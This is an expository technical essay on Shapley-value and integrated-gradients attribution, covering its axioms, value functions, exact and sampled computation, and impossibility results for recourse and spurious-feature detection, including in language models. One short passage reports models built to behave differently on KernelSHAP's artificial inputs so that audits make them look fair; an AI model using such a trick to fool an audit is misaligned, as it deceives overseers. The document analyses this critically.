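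For the model 2x₁ + 6x₁x₂x₃ with input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the game is twice the unanimity game of {1} plus six times the unanimity game of {1, 2, 3}. The first term gives 2 to x₁ and the second gives 2 to each feature, so the Shapley values are (4, 2, 2).

The proof needs all four axioms. In their 2017 paper introducing SHAP, Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry follows from their other requirements, but Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample. Switching the features on in one fixed order meets the other requirements, yet for x₁x₂x₃ it gives all the credit to the feature switched on last.

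Additivity is the hardest axiom to justify, because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning when you want to understand one model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) points out that without additivity, a rule could split the total equally among all features that have any effect. In the example above, each feature would get 8/3. Additivity rules this out, and for a linear model with independent features it gives each feature a sensible score, its coefficient times its distance from its mean. But additivity doesn't help when features are multiplied. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0, each gets a score of 1/2 in the model x₁x₂ at (10, 0.1), even though x₁ is a hundred times x₂.

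### Interventional and conditional value functions

The axioms constrain how to divide v, but not how to get v from the model. Sundararajan and Najmi think that the variety of methods in use makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless as an argument for any one of them. Apart from the single baseline, there are two main choices. The interventional value function keeps the known features at their actual values and draws the others from the data, regardless of the known ones:

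v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional value function draws the others only from cases that match the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

They agree when the features are independent. They can differ sharply when one feature is a copy of another. Suppose that f = x₁, that x₂ always equals x₁, and that both are equally likely to be 1 or −1, so that their mean is 0. For the input (1, 1), the values are:

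| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two choices differ when only x₂ is known. The interventional choice draws x₁ from all the data, which gives an average of 0. The conditional choice draws x₁ only from data that match the known x₂, so x₁ must be 1. Averaging over the two orders gives interventional scores of (1, 0) and conditional scores of (1/2, 1/2).

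The conditional scores don't violate the dummy axiom, even though they give credit to x₂, which the model f ignores. The axiom applies to the value function v, and x₂ changes the conditional v without changing f. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain this with a similar example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*.

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional choice on causal grounds. The numbers fed to a model cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. Setting x₁ by hand leaves the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, so the average output after this intervention is exactly the interventional v. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used interventional ones in their software as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the definition wrong, so in their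 view, approximating the definition more closely makes the scores worse.

Conditional scores can also be erratic. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but all seven still got non-zero conditional scores. If no other patient shares any exact value with the one being explained, learning any one feature identifies that patient. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, and all ten features end up with equal scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Treating nearby values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as a match.

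In another of their examples, the model is 100x + y, and the data consist of the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal numbers. With x fixed at 1, changing y from 0 to 1 raises the output, but the conditional score of y falls from about 16 to about −8, because x is more likely to be 0 when y is 1.

The case for the conditional choice is that the interventional one depends on the model's output at inputs that never occur, such as (1, −1) in the copy example. The models x₁, x₂ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ have the same output on every real input, and their conditional scores are all (1/2, 1/2). Their interventional scores are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (11, −10), so retraining a model could reverse the ranking of two correlated features without changing its predictions on real inputs.

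Developers can exploit this dependence on artificial inputs. Kumar and colleagues report that Slack and others (2020) built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones used by KernelSHAP, a popular program for estimating interventional scores. The resulting explanations made the models look fair. Conditional scores can also expose proxies. If a lender's model uses postcode as a stand-in for race, race can get a non-zero conditional score even if the model never uses race directly.

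But conditional scores depend on which features the user includes. Suppose the model outputs the product ab, where a and b are independent with mean 0 and both equal 1 in the input. Each then scores 1/2. If the user adds a third feature, c, that is an exact copy of b and that the model ignores, the score of a rises to 2/3, while b and c get 1/6 each. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different results if only one includes a redundant feature.

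Neither the interventional nor the conditional choice handles causal relations between features well. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, analyse cases where one feature causes another, for example when income affects savings. If the model reads only savings, the interventional choice gives income no credit for its indirect effect. If the model reads only income, the conditional choice gives savings credit for an output it doesn't affect. They propose scoring the causal links instead of the features, and prove that their method is the only one that satisfies four axioms suited to this setting. The user has to supply the causal graph, which is often hard to know.

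With a single baseline, the axioms can be stated for f itself. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that this version of Shapley values is unique by adding two requirements to the usual axioms. Scores must not depend on the units of measurement, and if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it must never lower its score. If proportionality replaces the second requirement, the unique method is integrated gradients (IG). Proportionality requires scores to be proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Shapley gives (170, 46) and IG gives (180, 36), which has the required ratio of 5 to 1.

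The interventional scores average these single-baseline scores over the data, and they keep the dummy property for f. They are useful for finding which inputs the model uses. Conditional scores are useful for finding what each input's value reveals about the output, if the user can estimate the conditional distributions.

### Scores for irrelevant features

Even with independent features, where the two choices agree, Shapley values can conflict with another natural idea of importance. A set of features is an abductive explanation if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the model's output, whatever the other features are, and no smaller part of the set does so. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that in some models an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value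 while a relevant one has a value of zero.

For example, let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is 0 if x₂ = 1 and 4 if x₂ = 0. For the input (1, 1), x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not, because fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1 and fixing x₂ = 1 does not.

The average output is 1.5. It is 1 once x₁ is known, 0.5 once x₂ is known, and 1 once both are. Adding x₁ first changes the average output by −0.5 and adding it second changes it by +0.5, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 0. Adding x₂ first changes the average output by −1 and adding it second leaves it unchanged, so its Shapley value is −0.5.

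*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends such failures to Boolean functions with arbitrarily many variables. These functions output only 0 or 1, so the problem doesn't depend on unusual output values like 4. The proof adds a new variable to a smaller function in a way that carries over that function's marginal contributions. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that using Shapley values in high-risk areas will inevitably lead people to overlook important features. That conclusion goes further than the theorems, which establish that such models exist in every size but not how often trained models behave this way.

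*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers several objections. One is that relevance should be defined by the smallest sets of features that guarantee the prediction, instead of by all such sets that contain nothing superfluous. The paper responds that most of its examples have only one set with nothing superfluous, so the two definitions agree on them. It also reports that Shapley values do not track the features that matter for adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that alter the prediction. It defends its definition of the Shapley value as the established one in the literature.

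The last reply is a fair criticism of existing software, but the failures come from the value function, not from Shapley's formula. Let v(S) instead be 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 if not. Adding an irrelevant feature never changes v from 0 to 1, so its score is always zero. Adding a relevant feature does so at least once and never changes v from 1 to 0, so its score is positive. In the example, the scores become (1, 0).

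This value function ignores the size of an effect because it measures only whether a set of features guarantees the exact output. For the model x₁ + 0.001x₂, only both features together do so, so each gets 1/2. The usual value function measures average effects, which can cancel out. Shapley's theorem gives no reason to prefer either value function.

### Where exact computation is feasible

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Van den Broeck and others that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard. #P is a class of counting problems, such as finding how many of the 2ᵈ settings of d switches satisfy a logical formula. Theorists believe its hardest problems are even harder than NP-complete problems.

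Completeness shows why Shapley values are hard to compute. Suppose a network outputs 1 when a formula is satisfied and 0 otherwise, and each feature is an independent coin flip. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output, and the average output is the fraction of settings that satisfy the formula. A fast way to compute the scores would therefore give a fast way to count the formula's solutions.

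Computing Shapley values is hard even with one baseline, when the average is trivial to compute. A neuron that fires when a weighted sum passes a threshold acts as a weighted voting game, and computing Shapley values for such games is a classic #P-hard problem.

Interventional scores are easy to compute exactly for linear models and decision trees. In a linear model, a feature's score is its coefficient times its distance from its mean. For a decision tree, the calculation compares the input with one baseline at a time. Each leaf is reached only if some number *a* of the features have their actual values and *b* others have their baseline values. As the features switch from baseline to actual values in a random order, the tree reaches the leaf when the last of the *a* features switches, provided that none of the *b* features has switched yet. Each of the *a* features brings the tree to the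 leaf in (*a* − 1)! *b*!/(*a* + *b*)! of the orders, and gets that fraction of the leaf's output. Each of the *b* features takes the tree away from the leaf in *a*! (*b* − 1)!/(*a* + *b*)! of the orders, and loses that fraction. Adding these amounts over all leaves and baselines gives the exact scores without listing any sets of features.

Work from 2025 has extended the range of models for which Shapley values can feasibly be computed exactly. Boetius and colleagues cite exact methods for additive models, some kernel methods, and restricted architectures such as tensor networks and certain graph neural networks. Exact computation remains computationally hard for general neural networks. The choice of value function also affects feasibility. Kumar and colleagues note that exact conditional scores require knowledge of 2ᵈ different distributions.

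### What sampling guarantees

For a general network, the standard solution is to average over n random orders of the features instead of all of them. If every movement of the output when feature i switches on lies between −1 and 1, as it must when the output is a probability, then Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of an error of ε or more is at most

2 · exp(−nε²/2)

To keep this chance below 5% for an error of 0.05, n must be at least 2 · ln(40)/0.05², or about 2,950.

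That number applies to one feature, however many others there are. A guarantee for all features at once needs more samples, because the chances of failure can add up, but the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features. It takes about 5,350 orders for 20 features and 8,480 for 1,000. Each order provides a sample for every feature and takes d + 1 model calls, so 20 features require about 112,000 calls, compared with about a million to evaluate every set.

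The number of sampled orders needed depends more on the required accuracy than on the number of features, because halving the error takes four times as many orders. The error is also absolute, so it doesn't shrink when the scores are small. If 1,000 features share a total of at most 1, their average score is at most 0.001, and an error of 0.05 could hide almost all of the scores. Reducing the error to 0.0005 for every feature would take about 85 million orders. However, Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, and scores often converge much faster when the movements vary little.

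### How Verified SHAP bounds the exact score

Verified SHAP replaces this statistical guarantee with lower and upper bounds that are certain to contain each interventional or single-baseline score. It narrows the gap between them until the user is satisfied or the bounds meet.

To bound the score of feature i, the algorithm divides all sets that leave out i into branches. The sets in a branch all include certain features and exclude certain others, with the rest free to vary. The algorithm then uses bound propagation, a technique from neural network verification, to find lower and upper limits, L and U, on how much adding feature i can change v within each branch. It treats each free feature as a switch that can take any value from 0 to 1, and carries lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer.

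The branch also needs a weight Λ, the total weight that the Shapley formula gives to its sets. If the branch includes r features and excludes e, the weight is r! e!/(r + e + 1)!. This is the share of random orders in which feature i comes after all the included features and before all the excluded ones. Theorem 3.1 then states that

Σ ΛL ≤ φᵢ ≤ Σ ΛU

where both sums run over the branches. The proof is short. A Shapley value is a weighted average of contributions with positive weights, and replacing each contribution by its branch's lower or upper limit can only lower or raise the average.

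If the bounds are too far apart, the algorithm picks a branch that contributes a lot to the gap and splits it in two, including a further feature in one half and excluding it from the other. In the worst case, it continues until every branch holds a single set, where the bounds are exact. It therefore always finishes, but it may need 2ᵈ⁻¹ branches.

As an example, consider the score of x₁ for the model ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃), with input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros. Write m₂ and m₃ for the switches of the other two features. Adding x₁ changes the output by

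ReLU(1 + m₂ − m₃) − ReLU(m₂ − m₃)

which always lies between 0 and 1. With a single branch of weight 1, the score is therefore between 0 and 1.

We now split on x₃. Without x₃, the change is (1 + m₂) − m₂, or exactly 1. With x₃, it is m₂ − 0, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Each branch has weight 1/2, so the score is between 1/2 and 1. Splitting the second branch on x₂ gives a change of 1 with weight 1/3 and a change of 0 with weight 1/6. The score is therefore exactly 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, calculated from three branches instead of four sets.

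Splitting saves the most computation when a feature's contribution is constant over large branches. In a linear model, the contribution is constant everywhere, and Boetius and colleagues prove that the first step gives the exact score if the bound propagation uses linear bounds. The proof covers the version that bounds each feature's contribution directly. Their main algorithm bounds v so that all features can share the same branches, and its first step is not exact. For x₁ + x₂ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), v ranges from 0 to 2, and the first bounds on each score are −2 and 2, although both scores equal 1.

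Boetius and colleagues tested the algorithm on small networks for tabular data, with 100 background rows, a single graphics card and a time limit of ten minutes. They compared it with ExactSHAP, which evaluates every set. The table gives median run times. "Within 10%" means that half the gap between the bounds was at most 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Features | ExactSHAP | Verified SHAP, within 10% | Verified SHAP, exact |
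|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | out of memory | 17 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | out of memory | 127 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | out of memory | 81 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | out of memory | 37 s | not reached |
| Breast cancer | 30 | out of memory | 49 s | not reached |
| Annealing | 38 | out of memory | 269 s | not reached |
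| Sonar | 60 | out of memory | 13 s | not reached |

The number of features is a poor predictor of how hard the computation will be. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, the algorithm found no tight bounds, even though two of the networks had only two hidden layers of four or eight neurons each. On the Mushroom data, run time grew only in proportion to the size of the network, up to 32,768 hidden neurons. The complexity of the learned function matters more, and the width of the first bounds predicts fairly well how many branches a run will need.

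The largest exact result was for a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. Boetius and colleagues divided an image into 64 squares, which gives more than 10¹⁹ sets of squares, and computed the exact scores in 34 seconds with a zero baseline. This was possible because the network's output stayed constant across huge numbers of sets.

Sampling is still much faster for a rough answer. On the three largest tabular problems with known exact scores, one run of KernelSHAP took far less time than Verified SHAP, but gave no indication of its error. Neither KernelSHAP nor TreeMSR, a newer sampling method, matched Verified SHAP's accuracy within the graphics card's memory. Tests against the exact scores also confirmed that LeverageSHAP is more accurate than KernelSHAP on larger problems too, and showed that TreeMSR's accuracy varies widely between datasets.

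### Exact scores and the user's question

Boetius and colleagues say they aim only to compute SHAP scores correctly, not to defend the axioms behind them. A correct score can still mislead, as in the earlier family t − at², where a score could be positive while the slope was negative. Kumar and colleagues give a similar one-feature model, 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. A person with x = 1 gets a score of exactly 2 and may try to raise x further, but the output is already at its maximum. Because the model has only one feature, neither the choice of value function nor sampling error can explain the misleading score.

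Professionals make similar mistakes. In a 2020 study by Kaur and others, cited by Kumar and colleagues, many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

A well-chosen baseline can make a Shapley value more relevant to the question being asked. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age, so that those features score zero. But a Shapley value still averages over many combinations of changes, and the applicant may want to know the effect of just one. If a lender approves a loan only when income and savings are both high enough, and the applicant falls short on both, each shortfall scores exactly −1/2 compared with a successful applicant. Yet raising income alone would make no difference, because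 the lender would still refuse the loan.

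## Why attribution scores can fail to reveal how a model behaves

The loan applicant would be wrong to treat an exact score as a forecast of what happens when income alone changes. In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such forecasts can fail for every complete and linear attribution method, including integrated gradients (IG) and the usual form of SHAP, even when the scores are exact. They showed that a user who has only the scores cannot be sure of doing better than tossing a coin.

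### Attribution as a hypothesis test

The theorem requires the user's question to be stated as a hypothesis test. The test concerns how the output changes as xⱼ, the value of feature j in a fixed input x, moves by up to a fixed distance δ in either direction. The null and alternative hypotheses are two incompatible descriptions of that behaviour. For a watermark, the null hypothesis could be that the output stays constant over the whole range, and the alternative that it changes by at least some amount ε.

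A test takes the attribution scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. For example, the rule "reject if the score is above 0.1 in absolute value" is a test that always returns 0 or 1. A test's specificity is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when the null is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null when the alternative is true. Each is the lowest such probability across all models in the class for which the relevant hypothesis is true.

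A perfect test has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. A test that rejects at random with probability 0.3, regardless of the scores, has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 for any rejection probability, so a test beats guessing only if their sum is greater than 1.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the baseline must have some chance of giving feature j a value more than δ away from xⱼ, which is nearly always true when the baseline is the training data. Second, the class of possible models must contain enough piecewise linear functions to combine each behaviour near x with a different slope further away. A class of moderately large ReLU networks qualifies, because ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions.

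Theorem 3.3 states that, under these assumptions, every test based on a complete and linear method satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

### Models with the same score and opposite behaviour

Theorem 3.3 follows from Theorem 3.4, which states that for any of these behaviours near x and any number c, some model in the class behaves that way near x and has a score of exactly c for feature j.

For the proof, it is enough to consider models that are sums of one-feature functions. Let u be the function of feature j. Linearity makes feature j's score the one that u would get alone, and completeness fixes that score at

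u(xⱼ) − E[u(Xⱼ)]

where Xⱼ is a random baseline value. The first term depends only on the model's behaviour near x, but the average also depends on what u does further away.

Let b(t) be 0 when t is within δ of xⱼ, and otherwise the distance from t to the nearest edge of that range. A ReLU network can compute b with two neurons. Replacing u with u + λb changes nothing near x and lowers the score by λ · E[b(Xⱼ)]. Because the baseline sometimes falls outside the range, E[b(Xⱼ)] is positive, so we can choose λ to produce any score.

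The proof of Theorem 3.3 takes one model that satisfies the null hypothesis and one that satisfies the alternative, and modifies both so that feature j has the same score in each. If the other features have the same functions in both models, all the scores match, so the test rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both. Its specificity is then at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p, so their sum is at most 1.

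Suppose the one-feature model f(t) = 0.7t² − t is explained at t = 1, with a baseline that is either √0.6 or −√0.6 (about ±0.77) with equal chance. The output at 1 is −0.3. The average output at the baseline is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, because the linear terms cancel. Every complete method therefore gives the feature a score of −0.3 − 0.42 = −0.72. But the slope at 1 is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4, so a small increase in t raises the output.

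Two other models get the same score and behave differently near 1:

| Model | Slope at t = 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7t² − t | 0.4 | −0.72 |
| −0.3 + 0.8 · max(0, 0.9 − t) | 0 | −0.72 |
| −0.72t | −0.72 | −0.72 |

The second model is constant for all t above 0.9. Two models can also be identical near the input but have different scores. For example, subtracting 1.6 · max(0, 0.9 − t) from the first model changes nothing above t = 0.9 but moves the score from −0.72 to +0.72.

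### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two end-tasks. In recourse, a person wants to know whether raising a feature, such as income, would raise or lower the output. In the spurious-feature task, a developer wants to know whether the output depends at all on a feature that should not matter, such as a watermark. The theorem covers both tasks because they concern the model's behaviour in a range around x.

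For recourse, this means that the sign of a feature's score doesn't guarantee which way the output will move when that feature changes. A separate theorem shows that reliable recourse advice also conflicts with stability. For spurious features, the score doesn't establish whether the model depends on the feature near x, since it can be zero when the dependence is strong and large when there is none.

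The theorem also holds for small ranges, so it covers the local task that the plain gradient solves. It does not apply to the gradient because the gradient is not complete. But the gradient's guarantee does not extend to larger changes, such as raising an income by a fifth.

### How often the sign is wrong

The theorem is about the worst case, which may not be typical. Proposition 3.10 of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that, averaged over a family of simple models, the score has the wrong sign relative to the slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

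The proof needs a baseline with a mean of zero, and this condition matters. Among models of the form at² + bt, with a and b each drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the input and baseline from the example above give the wrong sign for 27.5%. With a single baseline at 0.9, the sign is wrong for fewer than 1%, because the score then measures the change in output over the last tenth of a unit, which closely tracks the slope. Even 27.5% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the sign can carry some information on average in a family where it guarantees nothing, and how much it carries depends on the baseline.

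Averaging over trained networks is more realistic than averaging over random quadratics. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, computed SHAP and IG scores for various features, and compared the scores with how the networks' outputs responded when those features changed. They checked whether the output rose or fell for recourse, and whether it varied or stayed flat for spurious features.

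They then tried every threshold for turning a score into a yes or no, and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate as an ROC curve, where random guessing gives the diagonal. The results for SHAP and IG lay near the diagonal, including for recourse on a wine-quality dataset and for spurious features on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

Accuracy alone would have made the scores look more useful than they were. If the output varies in nine cases out of ten, a test that always returns "varies" is right 90% of the time without using the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues compared each test's accuracy with that of guessing on the same unbalanced data and found that the tests did no better.

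So ordinary training, with no adversary manipulating the networks, was enough to make the scores nearly useless for both tasks. But the networks were small and the experiments are several years old, so the results are weak evidence about large language models.

### What a user would have to know about the model

Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, and the proof may rely on functions with bends that training would never produce. But this objection can restore a guarantee only if someone can state which functions training rules out and show that the model in question is not one of them.

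Limiting the model's curvature would, in some cases, make IG scores informative about its slope at the input. With a single baseline, dividing a feature's IG score by the feature's difference from its baseline value gives the model's average slope in that feature along the path. If the model's curvature is at most M, the slope at the input differs from that average by at most M/2 times the straight-line distance between baseline and input.

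Suppose a model's only feature is 1 unit above its baseline and has a score of 0.3. If M, the limit on how fast the slope can change, is 0.5, the slope at the input is between 0.05 and 0.55, so it must be positive. If M is 1, the slope is between −0.2 and 0.8, so it could be positive or negative. The condition becomes stricter as features are added. When 100 features each move by 1 unit, the straight-line distance from the baseline to the input is 10, so M has to be a tenth as large to give the same precision. A ReLU network has no finite M at its kinks, where the slope changes abruptly.

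Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, studied the same issue without choosing a particular end-task. They start from the set of models that a user considers possible and that agree with the observed prediction. The explanation rules out some of these models. They call it informative if the remaining set has lower Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

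By this measure, gradients are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, but they become informative if the possible models all have small gradients and little curvature. SHAP is not informative if the model could be any decision tree, but it becomes informative if the trees are shallow.

The gradient passes the local sensitivity test but fails this criterion because it fixes the function's slope at only one point, leaving the function free to fit random labels everywhere else. The criterion is strict in this respect, since a user may care only about that point. It is also lenient, because an explanation can satisfy it by narrowing the set of possible models without answering the user's question.

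Günther and colleagues suggest two remedies. A developer could disclose facts about the model, such as how smooth it is, or could explain a whole region instead of a single input. The quadratic example shows why a region helps. At t = 1.1 the score is −0.673, which is 0.047 higher than at t = 1, and the output is higher by the same amount. For any one-feature model, two complete scores with the same baseline differ by exactly as much as the outputs do. The user could also have learned the difference between the outputs by running the model at both inputs.

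Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods would be appropriate for this without such extra information. Their theorems support that view when nobody has established anything about the model. A lender that uses a shallow decision tree is in a much better position to explain its decisions.

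### From numbers to tokens

Language models take tokens as input, and a token cannot be moved by a small distance δ, so Theorem 3.3 does not apply as stated. But the same proof works for a question about replacing one token with another.

Suppose a user wants to know how a model's output would change if "nurse" became "surgeon" in a prompt, and the attribution method uses a blank token as its baseline. If the output is a sum of one number u(token) for each position, a complete and linear method gives "nurse" a score of u(nurse) − u(blank). This score doesn't depend on u(surgeon), so "nurse" can score zero even if replacing it with "surgeon" would change the output a lot.

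If the user had asked about replacing "nurse" with the blank token, the score would have been exactly right for this additive model. But real language models are not additive. Suppose a prompt contains two phrases, either of which is enough to make a model refuse, and the output is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of each phrase is 1/2, but deleting either one alone has no effect.

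Even the function f is partly the user's choice. Sarpong and Commey point out that the "prediction" could be the logit of one token, the probability of a whole answer or whether the answer is correct, and that the "features" could be tokens, sentences or documents. Any guarantee applies only to the combination the user picked.

Later experiments on language models mostly test whether high-scoring tokens matter more than other tokens, which is a different property from the one Bilodeau and colleagues studied. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attention weights and gradients on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removed the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserved less of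 the prediction than the high-scoring tokens did.

The win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations of model, English dataset and method. Basu and Chakraborty describe these explanations as worse than random and warn that they mislead users. But useless methods would fall below 50% in about 28 of the 56 combinations by chance, so most combinations did carry some information. A few were still much worse than chance. Gradients for GPT-2, for example, had a win rate of 29.5% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

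The results depended heavily on how tokens were removed. On that sentence task, attention weights for a Llama 3.2 model won 86% of comparisons when the other tokens were deleted, but only 43% when tokens from other examples replaced them. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate was higher with replacement (92%) than with deletion (71%). Deletion leaves broken text that the model rarely saw in training, and replacement can introduce misleading content, so neither is a neutral way to check an explanation.

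Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that one common test of attribution scores favors methods that give higher scores on average. The test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, so these methods keep more of the text and the prediction changes less, even if they rank the tokens badly. When Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words, no method was consistently best at picking tokens that preserve the prediction on Llama and Mistral models.

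Some results are more favourable. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) tested new gradient-based scores on six language models and found that they did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 comparisons. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that simple methods worked well on models fine-tuned for a single task, but generally less well on models trained to follow instructions. Both results concern which tokens matter, and a method can identify those tokens well without showing what a particular change would do.

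The direction of an effect seems harder to recover than its size. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a small neural classifier to detect positive or negative sentiment from 116 latents of a sparse autoencoder in GPT-2 Small, and computed SHAP and IG scores for the latents in that classifier. Then they increased each latent in the language model itself and measured how far its output shifted between the words "wonderful" and "awful".

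For both SHAP and IG, the size of the score had a correlation of about 0.28 with the size of the effect. Including the direction of the effect gave correlations of −0.16 for SHAP and −0.05 for IG, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Scores from different attribution methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods was poor evidence that they were right about the model.

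This looks like the failure the theorem predicts, but it could have another cause. The scores explained the small classifier, while the interventions changed the language model, which may use the same latents differently. So even a perfect explanation of the classifier could have failed this test.

### When the user has a different question

Completeness is useful to someone who wants to divide up a known difference between two outputs rather than predict what a change near x would do. *DeltaTrace* (2026) describes a way to do this for language models. The method runs the model on a prompt, runs it again with selected tokens masked, and measures how much the model's score for a fixed response differs. It then divides that difference among the tokens. The shares add up to the measured difference, and a passage's share is the sum of its tokens' shares.

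A user can rely on that total because it comes from two actual runs of the model. In the refusal example, masking both phrases has a total effect of 1. It is reasonable to give each phrase half of that effect, but the half is not the effect of masking one phrase alone.

Other users want to learn about the data rather than the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews results on suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel noise. Suppose x₁ is the target plus some noise, and x₂ is a separate measurement of the same noise. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the target exactly. SHAP and IG generally give x₂ a non-zero score, which correctly reflects the model's use of x₂, but a user would be wrong to conclude that x₂ on its own predicts the target.

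In a well-known case from 2019, researchers found that the attribution map of a classifier for horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, and that the watermark appeared mainly in one class. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that people wrongly generalized from these two observations to the claim that attribution reveals what a model has learned. It concludes that attribution scores mainly reflect how much a feature stands out, rather than how informative it is for the task. If so, a prominent watermark could receive a high score whether or not it helps to tell horses from cars.

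Researchers can test an attribution method by planting a shortcut in a model's training data, because they then know which features the method should identify. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) did this for text classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, using words that gave away the label. Versions of attribution methods that earlier work had dismissed as inferior sometimes found these words better than the versions it had favored. This suggests that attribution can reveal some shortcuts, but that a developer who doesn't know the shortcut has little basis for choosing a method.

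### Running the model on changed inputs

The simplest way to answer many of these questions is to change the input and run the model again. If an applicant wants to know whether an extra 5,000 a year would change the lender's decision, one run with the higher income gives the answer. The theorem does not rule this out, because it limits only tests that use the scores alone. SHAP and IG also run the model on many changed inputs, but they average the results into one number per feature, which can discard the output the user needs.

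Answering a question about a whole range of feature values takes more runs of the model. Theorem 5.1 of Bilodeau and colleagues covers the spurious-feature task for a model whose output changes no faster than a known rate L as feature j varies. The test draws n random values of the feature within δ of xⱼ and reports dependence if any of them changes the output. If the output is constant over that range, the test never reports dependence, so its specificity is 1.

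If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, one run could still miss the change. But the output can't jump, so it must also differ from the original for a distance of at least ε/L on either side of that point. If the point is at the edge of the range, only one of these sides lies inside. The range has length 2δ, so each random value has a chance q of at least ε/(2Lδ) of revealing the change. The sensitivity is therefore at least

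1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Bilodeau and colleagues give a chance per run of 2ε/(Lδ), which is four times the value for a point at the edge of the range. Counting both sides of a point well inside the range would only double the edge value. With ε = 0.1, L = 2 and δ = 1, the more cautious edge value is q = 0.025, and 119 runs give a sensitivity of at least 95%. Specificity and sensitivity then sum to at least 1.95, compared with a maximum of 1 for SHAP or IG under the conditions of Theorem 3.3.

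L is rarely known for a large network, but a weaker guarantee is possible without it. Suppose a tester makes 3,000 independent random changes to a feature and none has an effect. If the share of changes with an effect were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that fewer than about one change in 1,000 has an effect.

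This bound requires no assumptions about the model and works for tokens as well as numbers, but it applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the changes. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens reacts to one particular sequence of three tokens. A random sequence has about a 1 in 10¹⁴ chance of matching it, so a test of 3,000 random sequences would almost certainly miss it. The bound also does not cover other kinds of change, such as rewording a whole sentence when the test swapped single words.

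The other limitation is the amount of computation required. Testing each of 1,000 tokens with 3,000 changes takes three million runs. Changing tokens one at a time also misses cases like the refusal example, where only deleting both phrases has an effect. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 tokens, and many more groups of three or more.

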